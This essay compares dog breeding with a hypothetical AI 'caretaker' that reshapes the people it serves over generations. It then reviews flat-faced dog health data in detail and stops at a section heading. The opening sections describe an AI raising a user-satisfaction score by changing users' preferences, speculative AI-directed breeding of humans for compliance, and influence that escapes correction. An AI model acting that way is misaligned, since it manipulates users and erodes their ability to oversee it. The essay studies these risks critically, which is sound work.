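# How a powerful AI could reshape the people it serves over generations, and how harmful drift could be detected

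## The worry that a caretaker reshapes those in its care

A caretaker is a person, institution or AI system that provides for others and has the power to shape their traits. Dog breeders and schools are both caretakers. The animals or people they shape are the cared-for. Over many generations, a caretaker can change the cared-for a great deal, and some of the changes can cause harm that nobody wanted. For example, breeders who liked flat faces produced dogs that struggle to breathe. A few writers on artificial intelligence think something similar could happen to people. AI systems already advise, teach and keep company with very many people. If that continues for several generations, the systems might change what people want, how they learn and perhaps even who is born.

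### The argument in five steps

1. A caretaker has a preference about the cared-for, or works to a proxy, meaning a measurable stand-in for what matters. A breeder may treat looks as a proxy for a dog's quality. A company may treat users' approval as a proxy for their good.
2. The caretaker controls what passes on: which animals mate, which lessons pupils hear, which ideas reach an audience.
3. Traits that suit the preference, or score well on the proxy, become more common. After enough rounds the whole population has moved.
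4. Traits that the preference leaves out get worse, because they are tied to the favoured ones or because nothing keeps them up any longer.
5. The cared-for cannot object, or have changed in such a way that they no longer want to.

Control over what gets passed on is enough to cause change, but harm does not follow automatically. Natural selection does not aim at an animal's welfare, yet it often supports it. As Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) point out in *Gradual Disempowerment*, an animal's survival and reproduction often depend on being healthy, well fed and free of severe distress. A caretaker weakens that link, since an animal that could never find its own food may still breed if somebody looks after it. How much harm follows depends on how much the caretaker's preference leaves out, and on whether anything else still protects what it leaves out.

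In *The Origin of Species* (1859), Charles Darwin observed that breeders can hardly select for anything except what they can see, and that they rarely care about the inside of the animal. He also noted that parts of a body vary together, so selecting for one part changes others. Domestic breeds therefore fit "man's use or fancy", which may not match what is good for the animal.

### Why the argument needs neither malice nor intention

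Selection is any process that passes on, copies or rewards some traits more than others, through genes or through culture, and it does not require a plan. Darwin described a kind that he called unconscious selection. A man who keeps pointers breeds from his best dogs because he wants good dogs. He has no wish to alter the breed, yet over centuries owners like him do alter it. Darwin also described two sheep owners, Buckley and Burgess, whose flocks both came from the stock of a breeder named Bakewell. For more than fifty years neither man brought in outside blood. By the end the flocks looked like two different varieties, which neither man could have expected or wanted.

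Darwin also saw that nobody can recognise such changes unless someone measured or carefully drew the breed long before, or a little-changed population of it survives elsewhere. The English pointer came from Spain, but a traveller Darwin cites had seen no native dog there that resembled it. In modern terms, the Spanish dogs are a comparison group, a similar population that escaped the influence.

If selection in Darwin's account doesn't depend on the breeder's intentions, a machine can take the breeder's place. An optimizer is a system that searches for whatever scores highest on a measure, whether or not it has intentions. Social scientists call the danger Goodhart's law: once people make a number their target, it stops being a reliable guide to what it stood for. Heylighen (2026), in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, gives the example of scientists whose employers count their papers.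 They publish more papers, many of them partial or redundant, and the average quality probably falls, though none of the scientists set out to damage science. An AI system that optimizes a user satisfaction score could go wrong in the same way, and it could also raise the score by changing the people who give it.

### How this differs from an AI takeover

Much of the public argument about dangerous AI, including Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, concerns systems that kill people or rule them by force. Under a caretaker, people stay alive, probably in comfort, and nobody threatens them. There may be no event a court or newspaper could point to, and satisfaction surveys might look excellent every year.

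The idea of gradual disempowerment is closer to this worry. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose influence over society without AI systems coordinating to seize power, because machines become the more competitive choice for one job after another. In culture, they argue, ideas and practices have always needed people to sustain them, and those that ruined these people tended to disappear with them. This roughly limited how bad a culture could become. If AI systems can create and spread ideas by themselves, that limit no longer holds.

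Kulveit and colleagues write mainly about people losing influence. The caretaker worry is that the people themselves would change, which could happen even if they kept every formal power they have now. Citizens could vote freely for things that an upbringing by machines had taught them to like. One might object that culture has always taught people what to like, so there is no untouched human preference to protect. Kulveit and colleagues agree that culture has always done this, but they still think one can compare how well different cultures serve human welfare.

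*Memetic Capture* (2026) comes closer to the last step of the argument. It defines memetic capture as a process in which AI agents displace the ways communities produce, select, pass on and contest ideas, until culture no longer mainly serves human flourishing and people can no longer recognise the displacement. Researchers can use this definition to decide what to look for, but it is not evidence that any population has reached such a state.

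### The genetic route and the cultural route

Traits pass down through genes and through culture, at such different speeds that the two routes need separate treatment.

Genes pass on only when people have children, so one round of genetic selection on people takes a generation, or roughly 25 to 30 years. In *Human generation times across the past 250,000 years*, Wang, Al-Saffar and colleagues (2023) used patterns of mutation in whole genomes to estimate an average generation of 26.9 years, with fathers averaging 30.7 and mothers 23.2. At that rate, five rounds of selection would take more than 130 years.

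People learn from teachers, strangers and friends of their own age as well as from their parents, so a new habit can spread through a population within a single generation. *The Pace of Cultural Evolution* (Perreault, 2012) compared 573 rates of change in human artefacts with 503 rates of change in animal bodies. The typical rates are close over a single year, but over a thousand years the typical artefact measurement changes by about 42 per cent and the typical animal measurement by about 6 per cent. Culture still changed faster when Perreault recalculated the rates per generation.

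These figures describe things like pipe stems, projectile points and longhouses, so they support the general claim that culture changes faster, but they don't show how fast values change. Some traditions hardly change at all. Perreault mentions that Japanese smiths made swords in essentially the same way for nearly 700 years. The effects of AI could plausibly appear at very different speeds. A change to a popular chatbot could affect habits within months, while a change in how children learn would take decades to spread through a society.

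Researchers who study cultural evolution divide it into variation, transmission and selection. *Artificial Intelligence and the New Science of Culture* (2026) cites an argument by Brinkmann and colleagues that intelligent machines are changing all three. AI systems produce new cultural traits, such as game strategies, and chatbots pass ideas on. Recommender systems, the software that picks what each user sees, change whom people learn from. *Social physics in the age of artificial intelligence* (2026) adds that selection runs in both directions. Algorithms that filter content shape their users' preferences, while users shape the next generation of AI systems by rating answers during training and by choosing one product over another. The dog breeding Darwin described had no such loop, because the dogs did not choose their breeders. The loop could correct a bad influence or reinforce it, and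 we cannot tell which from theory alone.

The outcome to watch for on the cultural route is preference drift, a sustained change in what a population wants, caused here by an outside influence. It is unrelated to genetic drift, in which chance alone makes a gene variant more or less common, with no favoured direction. Because preference drift has a cause, an investigator can in principle find it by comparing people under the influence with people who are not. Preference drift need not be bad. A population that gradually came to dislike cruelty because of what its schools taught would also have drifted.

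### Where the idea comes from

Samuel Butler's *Darwin Among the Machines*, an 1863 letter to a New Zealand newspaper, predicted that man would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man". Butler thought people would probably be better off, because the machines would need human labour for their upkeep and so would treat people kindly. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to remove the need for human labour, and if they are right, this is a weak guarantee. The letter is partly a joke, with a passage on the courtship of steam engines, but it ends by calling for the destruction of every machine. Butler wrote that if people found this impossible, it would prove they had already accepted their bondage.

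In *The Abolition of Man*, C. S. Lewis (1943) considered what such power means across generations, with eugenics and scientific education as his subject. He argued that power over nature is always the power of some people over others, and that in breeding it is the power of earlier generations over later ones. Normally each generation resists the one before it. But if one age could make its descendants whatever it pleased, he argued, all later ages would be weaker, however good their machines, because the earlier age would have already decided how those machines would be used. Such an outcome is now called lock-in, a state in which values or traits can no longer change even when circumstances or better reasons call for it.

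Lewis gave two reasons why earlier educators had not managed this. Their schemes mostly failed because real mothers, nurses and children were obstinate. They also handed on a morality that bound them as well as their pupils, whereas the "Conditioners" of the future would choose a morality for others without being bound by it. He concluded that the Conditioners would have only their own impulses to guide them. This is open to dispute, since people who design a curriculum or train an AI system do not usually give up their moral beliefs to do it. The point about generations does not depend on that conclusion. Lewis imagined planners who knew what they were doing, but Darwin's sheep owners suggest that people can cause lasting change without knowing it.

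The image of people as pets comes from Marvin Minsky, an AI pioneer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. *Shaky, the first electronic person* (Darrach, 1970), a *Life* magazine article about an early robot, quotes him on what might follow once computers had control: "If we're lucky, they might decide to keep us as pets." Minsky was talking about machines that run an economy or a nuclear defence and that nobody could safely switch off, not about breeding. Darrach added, though, that a computer might override its ethical instructions without malice. Minsky also expected a machine with average human intelligence within three to eight years, so the article's dates are unreliable.

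A 2025 essay on the internet forum LessWrong, *Are we the wolves now?*, puts the pets and the breeding together. It asks what a superintelligence, meaning an AI far more capable than any human, might breed people for, and lists four possibilities:

- compliance and predictability, as in obedient dogs
- cognitive specialisation, with different groups suited to different mental tasks
- emotional stability, with less stress, fear and aggression
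- physical efficiency, such as resistance to disease or a smaller appetite for resources

In the essay's account, the process might start with gentle encouragement for people with favoured traits to pair up, move on to genetic changes in the name of preventing disease, and end with AI in charge of reproduction. This is speculation, since the essay offers no evidence that any AI system has such aims and doesn't explain how AI would gain control over reproduction. Of the traits it lists, compliance and calm would stop people from complaining, so a caretaker that favoured them would also remove a warning that something was wrong. The caretaker could encourage both traits without breeding, because upbringing and habit affect them too. The essay also raises the question of whether a placid population that suffers less would be worse off at all, which counting complaints could not answer.

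### Where the comparison with dogs may fail

Unlike dogs, people can speak, vote, leave, and switch providers on their own behalf. Kulveit and colleagues count voting and consumer choice among the main ways people hold institutions to account. They add that states and firms have needed human work and cooperation, which gives ordinary people some influence even between elections. They expect both kinds of influence to weaken as AI takes over the work. Even if that forecast is wrong, people vote and shop according to what they want, and the AI is influencing what they want. A choice of providers also helps little if all of them optimize for the same proxy. So it matters a good deal whether people influenced by an AI system still notice what is happening to them and still complain or switch.

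Developers aim to serve their users, while many dog breeders were pleasing themselves or a show judge. Heylighen goes further and argues that language models have no drive towards survival or dominance, because they never had to keep themselves alive as organisms do, and that their goals come from users' prompts. Other theorists, including Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, disagree. The caretaker argument relies on a gap between serving people and scoring well on a measure of service. This gap can exist without a hostile AI, since even a breeder who loves dogs can breed them badly. Experiments are needed to find out how wide the gap is in real systems and whether it changes what users want.

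The genetic route, unlike the cultural one, depends on reproduction. For now it stops at the second step, because no AI controls human breeding. Even if an AI gained that control, three rounds of selection would take most of a century, and people might notice and intervene in that time. It is easier to imagine an AI influencing reproduction without controlling it, through matchmaking or embryo selection, but how strong that influence would be is an open question.

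Harm from a caretaker is harder to detect in people than in dogs. A vet can examine a dog without sharing the breeder's taste, but the obvious way to find out how people's lives are going is to ask them, and a caretaker that has shaped their wants has also shaped their answers. Detecting harm would require a measure of welfare that depends neither on the caretaker's taste nor on preferences the caretaker has shaped. However, people, unlike dogs, can criticise their own culture and deliberately change it through teaching and argument. It is hard to test whether they would keep doing so once much of that teaching and argument ran through AI systems, because nobody has yet lived with such systems from childhood to old age.

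## How breeding for appearance made dogs ill

Bulldogs, French Bulldogs and Pugs have very short skulls, a condition vets call brachycephaly. Two equations from quantitative genetics, the study of traits that vary by degree, describe how breeding dogs for the look of their faces can also change their airways.

### The arithmetic of selection

The breeder's equation predicts how far one round of selection will move a population:

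R = h²S

S is the selection differential, the difference between the average of the animals that become parents and the average of the whole population. R is the response, the change in the population's average from one generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in a trait, from 0 to 1, that comes from genetic effects which parents reliably pass on. If it is 0, a breeder who always picks the most extreme parents will still get average puppies.

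Neither S nor h² depends on the breeder's reasons, so the equation applies equally to Darwin's unconscious selection.

A second equation gives the correlated response (CR), the change in a trait that nobody selected:

CR = i · h_x · h_y · r_g · σ_y

The breeder selects for trait x, and trait y changes with it. The selection intensity, i, is S divided by the standard deviation of x, which measures how widely x varies. The terms h_x and h_y are the square roots of the two traits' heritabilities. The genetic correlation, r_g, runs from −1 to 1 and measures how strongly, and in which direction, the genetic effects on x and y are related. The standard deviation of y is σ_y.

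In an illustrative breed with invented numbers, flatness of face and liability to airway trouble each have a heritability of 0.4, and the genetic correlation between them is 0.5. If the parents in each generation are half a standard deviation flatter-faced than average, faces become flatter by 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2 standard deviations per generation. Liability to airway trouble also rises, by the genetic correlation times the square roots of the two heritabilities (which multiply to 0.4) times the parents' difference from average, or 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 standard deviations.

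Liability here means a dog's total risk from all causes, and a dog falls ill when its liability passes a threshold. If 5 per cent of dogs are ill at the start, the threshold is about 1.64 standard deviations above the average. If selection then raises the average by one standard deviation over ten generations, the threshold is only 0.64 standard deviations above it, and about 26 per cent of dogs are ill. The first generation of selection raises the figure from 5 to 6 per cent, and the tenth raises it from 23 to 26. A breeder with a few litters a year could hardly notice the first increase.

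The example assumes that the heritabilities and the correlation stay constant and that nobody selects against illness. The heritability it uses is realistic. Ilska, McDonnell and Ladlow (2026), in *Quantitative genetic analysis of respiratory function and related traits*, analysed 4,301 results from a British test in which an assessor listens to a dog's breathing before and after exercise and grades it from 0 (clear) to 3 (severe). They estimated the heritability of the grade at 0.21 in Bulldogs, 0.28 in Pugs and 0.45 in French Bulldogs. A Finnish study, *Evaluation of brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome breeding test results in Finland*, reports 0.39 to 0.58 across several flat-faced breeds.

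The genetic correlation of 0.5 is much less certain, because nobody has published an estimate for muzzle length and airway disease. Ilska and colleagues did estimate the correlation between breathing grade and narrow nostrils, at 0.59 in French Bulldogs and 0.41 in Bulldogs, but only 0.09 in Pugs, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. So the side effects of selection may differ even between breeds that look alike.

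Selection also uses up the variation breeders would need to reverse it. As Ilska and colleagues note, the gene variants behind short skulls are now nearly universal in these breeds, so a Pug breeder who wanted longer muzzles would have few longer-muzzled Pugs to choose from. Breeders can still select for better breathing, which varies among these dogs, or cross them with other breeds. Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *A solution right under our nose?*, found that crosses of extreme flat-faced breeds were healthier, with behaviour and the bond with owners preserved.

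### Closed stud books and popular sires

Pedigree breeding can also harm dogs by narrowing their genetic diversity, whatever trait the breeder likes. A stud book is a breed's register of ancestry, and a closed one admits a puppy only if both its parents are already in it. In *Longevity of companion dog breeds*, McMillan, Bielby and colleagues (2024) list this rule and the repeated use of popular sires among the practices that have reduced diversity.

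Geneticists measure inbreeding as the chance that an animal's two copies of a gene descend from the same copy in an ancestor. In a closed population, that chance rises by about 1/(2Ne) per generation. Ne, the effective population size, is the size of an idealised, randomly mating population that would lose genetic diversity at the same rate. It can be far smaller than the number of dogs alive. With Nm breeding males and Nf breeding females, it is roughly 4NmNf/(Nm + Nf).

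Suppose 500 females breed with only 10 males. The effective population size (Ne) is then about 39, and inbreeding rises by about 1.3 percentage points a generation. After ten generations it reaches 12 per cent, close to the level in puppies whose parents are half-siblings. If the same number of dogs bred but half were male, Ne would be 510 and inbreeding would rise by about 0.1 percentage points a generation.

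Inbreeding does harm mainly through recessive variants, which cause disease only in an animal with two copies. A champion with one copy is healthy, but about half his puppies inherit it. If he fathers a large part of a generation, his descendants soon mate with one another, and some of their puppies get two copies. In the three breeds that Ilska and colleagues studied, untested sires fathered about five litters on average, but the standard deviation was eight to ten, so a minority of them must have fathered a great many.

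It is hard to say how much of the dogs' ill health comes from inbreeding. McMillan and colleagues found that purebred dogs in Britain lived slightly longer than crossbreds, with a median of 12.7 years compared with 12.0, although most earlier studies found the reverse. Ilska and colleagues found no detectable link between a dog's inbreeding and its breathing grade, but they compared dogs within breeds, so they would have missed any harmful variant that every member of a breed already has. Still, a closed stud book alone does not seem to explain why flat-faced dogs have trouble breathing, and their anatomy is a more direct explanation.

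### From a short skull to a blocked airway

A wolf's skull is about half as wide as it is long, while a Pug's is almost as wide as it is long. *Brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome* (Mitze, Barrs and colleagues, 2022) explains that selective breeding shortened the bones without shrinking the soft tissue to match. The nostrils are narrow. The soft palate, the flap at the back of the roof of the mouth, is too long and thick for the space and often overlaps the entrance to the windpipe. The tongue is large for the shortened head and pushes the palate further up. Vets call the resulting illness brachycephalic obstructive airway syndrome.

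A flat-faced dog's narrow airway tends to get narrower. The dog has to suck harder to draw in air, and the suction makes the soft tissue swell and pulls it inwards. The cartilage of the larynx also weakens over time and may collapse. Fawcett, Barrs and colleagues (2018), in *Consequences and Management of Canine Brachycephaly in Veterinary Practice*, mention laryngeal collapse in dogs as young as four and a half months.

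Dogs lose much of their heat by panting, so a narrow airway makes it harder for them to cool down. They have to work harder to move enough air, and the effort produces more heat. According to Fawcett and colleagues, panting also makes the airway swell, which reduces airflow further, so overheating and obstruction worsen each other. *‘Teleonomes in Tatters’*, a 2026 review by McGreevy, Mellor and colleagues, cites a heat-tolerance experiment in which 5 of 52 flat-faced dogs had to stop because of respiratory distress, compared with none of the 53 other dogs.

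Flat-faced dogs can also have trouble sleeping. When the throat muscles relax, the airway can close, as in human sleep apnoea, and the dog wakes. Some dogs sleep sitting up, or with an object in the mouth to hold the airway open. McGreevy and colleagues report significant sleep problems in 56 per cent of one group of dogs, but vets had referred these dogs for airway surgery, so the figure does not apply to flat-faced dogs in general.

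The same body shape also makes birth difficult, since a puppy with a broad head has to pass through its mother's pelvis. *Proportion of litters of purebred dogs born by caesarean section* (Evans and Adams, 2010), a survey of British breeders, found that more than 80 per cent of Bulldog, French Bulldog and Boston Terrier litters were born by caesarean. Some of these operations were planned as a precaution, so the figure does not show how many mothers could have given birth unaided. McGreevy and colleagues go further, saying that natural birth is rarely possible in extreme flat-faced dogs. Surgery saves the mother and her puppies, but it also allows a body shape that obstructs birth to persist.

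### What the clinical records show

An often-quoted comparison puts the lifespan of flat-faced dogs at 8.6 years, against 12.7 for others. It comes from *Epidemiological associations between brachycephaly and upper respiratory tract disorders in dogs* (O'Neill, Jackson and colleagues, 2015), which covered 1,200 dogs picked at random from the records of 96 English clinics, 200 from each of six breeds. Three breeds were extremely flat-faced (Bulldog, French Bulldog and Pug), and the others were Yorkshire, Border and West Highland White Terriers. Vets had recorded at least one upper airway disorder in 22.0 per cent of the flat-faced dogs and 9.7 per cent of the terriers. After adjustment for age, weight and other differences, the flat-faced dogs had 3.5 times the terriers' odds of such a disorder.

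The lifespan figures are weaker evidence because the two medians are based only on the 83 dogs that died during the study, 24 flat-faced dogs and 59 terriers. The flat-faced group was also much younger, with a median age of 1.5 years at the last record against 5.5 for the terriers, so few of its dogs could have died in old age. The causes of death are better evidence, though the numbers are tiny. Airway disorders accounted for four of the 24 flat-faced deaths and none of the 59 terrier deaths.

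O'Neill, Pegram and colleagues (2020), in *Unravelling the health status of brachycephalic dogs in the UK*, studied illness in general in a random sample of 22,333 dogs under veterinary care in 2016. Flat-faced dogs had 24 per cent more recorded disorders that year than crossbreds, after adjustment for age, weight, sex, neutering and insurance. Eight of the 30 most common disorders were more likely in flat-faced dogs than in all other dogs, including ulcers on the cornea, the clear front of the eye, for which the odds were 8.4 times as high. Two disorders, claw injuries and undesirable behaviour, were less likely, and the other 20 showed no clear difference.

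Before adjustment, the excess over crossbreds was 13 per cent. That figure understated the difference because the flat-faced dogs were younger, and many diseases are less common in young dogs. In the lifespan comparison, their youth instead made the flat-faced dogs look worse. The adjusted figure of 24 per cent may also understate the harm to the most extreme breeds, because the flat-faced group covered 34 breeds, of which the Chihuahua and the Shih-tzu were the most numerous.

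### The French Bulldog's lifespan

French Bulldogs had a life expectancy of 4.5 years, the lowest of any breed studied, compared with an average of 11.2 years across all breeds. Teng, Brodbelt and colleagues (2022) calculated these figures in *Life tables of annual life expectancy and mortality for companion dogs*, using data on 30,563 British dogs that died between January 2016 and July 2020, including 232 French Bulldogs.

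The method works well for a population of steady size, but the French Bulldog population was growing fast. Registrations with the Kennel Club, the main British pedigree registry, rose from 2,771 in 2011 to 39,266 in 2020. *Demography and disorders of the French Bulldog population under primary veterinary care* gives a median age of 1.3 years for French Bulldogs alive in 2013.

An invented breed shows how growth in a breed's numbers distorts the result. Suppose 10 per cent of its dogs die at the age of 3 and the rest at 12, for a true average of 11.1 years. If ten times as many puppies were born three years ago as twelve years ago, then for every 100 dogs that die at 3 this year, only 90 die at 12. The average age at death this year is therefore 7.3 years, even though the dogs' life expectancy has not changed. Teng and colleagues acknowledge this bias, and also point to real health risks early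 in life and to the small sample.

Survival analysis reduces the problem by including living dogs as well. A healthy six-year-old counts as having survived for six years, though nobody knows when it will die. McMillan and colleagues applied this method to 584,734 British dogs from 18 sources, about half of them dead, and estimated the French Bulldog's median lifespan at 9.8 years. The table compares their medians with the averages that Teng and colleagues calculated from deaths alone.

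| Breed | Mean from deaths alone (years) | Median with living dogs included (years) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| French Bulldog | 4.5 | 9.8 |
| Bulldog | 7.4 | 9.8 |
| Pug | 7.7 | 11.6 |
| Crossbred | 11.8 | 12.0 |
| Labrador Retriever | 11.8 | 13.1 |
| Border Collie | 12.1 | 13.1 |

Means and medians differ somewhat even in a stable population, but the estimates change most for the French Bulldog and the Pug, both of which had recently become much more popular. The second column may also be biased upward, because a registry still lists a dog as alive if nobody reports its death.

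Figures from other countries mostly fall between the two British ones. *Investigating the Life Expectancy at Birth of Companion Dogs in Portugal* gives the French Bulldog 6.3 years, the lowest of 20 common foreign breeds in the national registry. An owner survey, *Health status and disease prevalences in French bulldogs in Germany*, gives 8.3 years. It seems safe to say that French Bulldogs die younger than most dogs, and that the 4.5-year figure greatly exaggerates the gap. For flat-faced purebreds as a whole, McMillan and colleagues found a median of 11.2 years, against 12.8 for purebreds with medium-length skulls. That 1.6-year gap is a better guide than the frequently quoted four years, although both comparisons include many mildly flat-faced breeds.

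### Whether other breeding follows the same pattern

Meat chickens show that breeding can cause harm even when breeders aren't selecting for unusual looks. *Growth, efficiency, and yield of commercial broilers from 1957, 1978, and 2005* (Zuidhof et al., 2014) compared a modern strain with two that researchers had preserved without further selection since 1957 and 1978. All three ate the same feed, so the experiment could separate the effect of breeding from that of better feed. At eight weeks the birds weighed about 0.9, 1.8 and 4.2 kilograms, from oldest strain to newest.

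Many fast-growing chickens walk badly. Knowles and colleagues (2008), in *Leg Disorders in Broiler Chickens*, assessed 51,000 birds in Britain at an average age of 40 days. They rated 27.6 per cent as poor walkers and 3.3 per cent as almost unable to walk. Husbandry contributed as well as breeding, since flocks with shorter periods of darkness did worse. Commercial strains of turkey have such broad breasts that they have difficulty mating, and producers rely on artificial insemination, a close parallel to the caesarean births of Bulldogs.

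Breeding can also improve health when breeders select for it directly. The Seeing Eye, an American guide-dog school, chose which dogs to breed partly by the quality of their hips. *Genetics of Canine Hip Dysplasia* (Leighton, 1997) reported that in fewer than five generations the share of young German Shepherds with malformed hips fell from 55 to 24 per cent, and the share of young Labradors from 30 to 10 per cent. The school controlled its own breeding and could examine its dogs as they grew up, so it could select for healthy hips much more easily than thousands of independent breeders could.

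Breeders have only begun to select flat-faced dogs for breathing. Danish law allows only dogs with breathing grades of 0 or 1 to breed. In Britain the test is voluntary, and breeders seem to make some use of it. Among tested French Bulldogs, those that later bred averaged a grade of 0.60 and the rest 0.89, according to Ilska and colleagues. About half of them bred, so the parents were about 0.14 of a grade better than the tested group as a whole. With a heritability of 0.45, the breeder's equation implies an improvement of roughly 0.06 of a grade per generation. At that rate it would take about 16 generations to improve the average by one grade, even if every breeder took part. Most breeders don't take part, for reasons that have more to do with owners and institutions than with genetics.

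The best-known experiment on selecting for temperament began in 1959, when the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev started breeding silver foxes from fur farms and let only the tamest reproduce. Lyudmila Trut, who later ran the experiment, reported in *Early Canid Domestication* (1999) that in a typical year no more than 5 per cent of males and about 20 per cent of females became parents. Pups in the tamest class sought out people, whimpered for attention and licked their handlers. They made up 18 per cent of pups by the tenth generation and 35 per cent by the twentieth. After twelve generations, the tame foxes' resting level of stress hormones was slightly more than half that of a control group. Lower stress may well be an improvement for an animal that has to live among people, so selection for docility does not necessarily make captive animals suffer more.

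Some of the tame foxes also had floppy ears, curled tails and white patches. Belyaev inferred that selection on behaviour alone had produced these features, which are common in domestic animals. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2020) disputed this in *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome*. They traced the founding foxes to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada, where breeders had already been selecting foxes for decades, and found evidence of friendly and white-spotted farm foxes long before 1959. Inbreeding in a small population could also have made rare features common by chance. Trut and colleagues replied the same year, in *Belyaev's and PEI's Foxes: A Far Cry*, that the Canadian foxes were not comparable with Belyaev's. The dispute does not undermine the finding that the foxes became tamer. Determining whether this also changed their ears, tails and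 coats would require knowing how common those features were among the founders and in unselected foxes, and the published counts are too sparse for that.

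## Why the harm to dogs went uncorrected for a century

People noticed that extreme breeding was bad for dogs long before anyone did much about it. Darwin wrote in *The Variation of Animals and Plants Under Domestication* (1868) that some features of dog breeds "may be called monstrosities", among them the head shape and under-hanging jaw of Bulldogs and Pugs, and that selection could increase such a feature and fix it in a breed. He was explaining how the shapes arose and didn't say that the dogs suffered. By the early 1900s, people within the breeding community were saying that they did. McGreevy and colleagues quote warnings that the Bulldog's "typical points" made it more prone to disease and gave it "a sadly shortened duration of life".

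In 1999 Paul McGreevy and Frank Nicholas argued that the problem lay in the way pedigree breeding was organised. They identified five faults:

- breed standards that run counter to dogs' welfare
- too little selection for health
- too many inherited defects
- inbreeding in small breed populations
- a financial disincentive for vets to prevent inherited disease, since owners pay them to diagnose and treat it

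At that time nobody knew how common these diseases were among ordinary pets. McGreevy later proposed tracking inherited disorders across the whole dog population. This approach became VetCompass, a Royal Veterinary College programme that collects records from general veterinary practices. O'Neill and colleagues used it for their British studies of disease. Because the records cover healthy dogs as well as sick ones, researchers can compare flat-faced dogs with others of the same age and weight.

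People kept buying flat-faced dogs despite the evidence of harm. McGreevy and colleagues cite a VetCompass count of more than 2 million British dogs in 2019, in which 17.6 per cent belonged to flat-faced breeds. The French Bulldog was the most common breed among dogs under a year old, at 7.0 per cent.

VetCompass can also miss problems that owners don't recognize. It contains only what vets write down, and vets mostly examine what owners complain about. An owner who thinks a dog's breathing is normal has no reason to mention it.

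### Owners who think the breathing is normal

Normalisation means coming to see a harm as ordinary because everyone in the group has it. Packer, Hendricks and Burn (2012) measured it in *Do dog owners perceive the clinical signs related to conformational inherited disorders as 'normal' for the breed?* They surveyed the owners of 285 dogs from 68 breeds at a veterinary referral hospital. Each owner described how often their dog struggled for breath and what noises it made, then said whether it had a breathing problem. By the researchers' criteria, 31 of the dogs had the airway disease that comes with a short skull, but 58 per cent of their owners (about 18 people) said there was no breathing problem. The exact percentage is uncertain because the group was small and came from one hospital.

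More recent evidence supports this. In their crossbreeding study, Youens and colleagues put both kinds of question to 51 Pug owners in 2024. Of these, 26 gave answers that passed the threshold for clinically relevant airway disease, but only 15 owners said their dog had a breathing problem. So at least 11 owners described the symptoms without regarding them as a problem. Pugs also scored worse than Pug crosses on detailed questions about sleeping and eating, but their owners were not significantly more likely to report a problem with either.

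Some of these owners did notice problems. Of the Pug owners, 43 per cent said their dog had trouble with heat. Only 59 per cent rated their dog's quality of life as excellent, compared with 92 and 81 per cent of owners of the two kinds of cross.

A symptom can even become a selling point. Many people choose flat-faced breeds partly because they seem lazy and need little exercise. *You could get the best of both breeds* (Youens, O'Neill and colleagues, 2026) points out that this "laziness" probably reflects trouble breathing. If so, some buyers have unknowingly been choosing a sign of illness, and breeders who met that demand have been selecting for it.

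### Breed standards, vets and buyers

A breed standard is a written description of the ideal dog, and show judges reward the dogs that come closest to it. Breed clubs began to form in the mid-nineteenth century, and the Kennel Club followed in 1873, so enthusiasts for a breed came to define what a good example of it looked like. British standards specify a "short and broad" muzzle for the Bulldog and a "tightly curled" tail for the Pug. Researchers link the curled tail to spinal disease. Every British standard also includes an instruction to breeders and judges to avoid exaggerations that would harm a dog's health. But a judge who can easily see a curled tail may see little sign in the show ring of how the dog breathes at night.

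A Swedish survey cited by Youens and colleagues found that show judges thought it essential to follow the breed standard even when health suffered, while owners, breeders and vets disagreed. So in Sweden, at least, breeders as a group were not the main defenders of the standards, although a breeder who wanted to win at shows still had to satisfy the judges.

Vets have a clear financial interest in unhealthy breeds. In the crossbreeding study, the median owner estimated spending £41.67 a month on vets for a Pug and about £10 for a Pug cross. It is harder to show that this money influenced what vets did. They carried out much of the research on these diseases, and most of those in the Swedish survey favoured restrictions on breeding. Vets' focus on treating individual dogs may matter as much as their pay. A vet who widens a dog's airway helps that dog, but the dog can still pass its skull shape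 on to its puppies.

Buyers also sustained the trade. Flat faces resemble babies' faces, which may be why some people are drawn to them. Owners of flat-faced breeds told researchers that looks influenced their choice more than general health or long life. The Pugs in the crossbreeding study had cost a median of £1,075, compared with £500 and £600 for the two crosses, so a breeder who switched to the healthier crosses might have earned about half as much per puppy.

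When a dog is ill, the owner normally pays, not the breeder. But in 2023, a tribunal in New South Wales found that a Bulldog puppy with severe airway disease failed the "acceptable quality" test in Australian consumer law. If other courts agreed, breeders would have a financial reason to care about their dogs' breathing.

### Whose taste ruled

If public demand produced the flattest faces, most people should like them best. Youens, O'Neill and colleagues (2025), in *Beauty versus the beast*, tested this with 4,899 people in Britain. They used an AI image generator and editing software to make three pictures each of a French Bulldog, a Pug and a Bulldog: the breed as it typically looks now, a less extreme version with a longer muzzle and tail and fewer wrinkles, and a more extreme version. Participants scored each picture from 1 to 10 on five questions.

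The less extreme dog won on every question in every breed. The mean scores for two of the breeds were:

| Question | Less extreme | Typical now | More extreme |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pug: how attractive? | 5.29 | 3.20 | 2.00 |
| Pug: how much would you like to own it? | 3.91 | 2.38 | 1.61 |
| French Bulldog: how attractive? | 5.28 | 3.16 | 2.14 |
| French Bulldog: how much would you like to own it? | 3.38 | 2.11 | 1.61 |

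Owners of purebred flat-faced dogs also preferred the less extreme versions. This suggests that the typical Pug has a flatter face than even Pug owners would choose, and that the taste of a smaller group, including breeders and show judges, has determined how the breed looks. Hardly anyone offered Pugs with longer muzzles, so buyers could rarely choose one.

The study has several limitations. Ninety-one per cent of participants were women, 20 per cent worked with animals, and the researchers recruited largely through dog groups, vets and welfare charities. Everyone saw the pictures in the same order. Participants also had to rate how healthy and how ethically bred each dog looked, which may have hinted at the right answer. Giving a picture a low score is also easier than turning down a puppy. The low scores for wanting to own any of these dogs suggest that many participants were not potential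 buyers.

Show judges can't be the whole explanation either. Only 18 of the 51 Pugs in the crossbreeding study were on the Kennel Club's register, so most came from outside the official pedigree system. The shows may have set a fashion that other breeders copied because it sold.

### Testing what a dog can do

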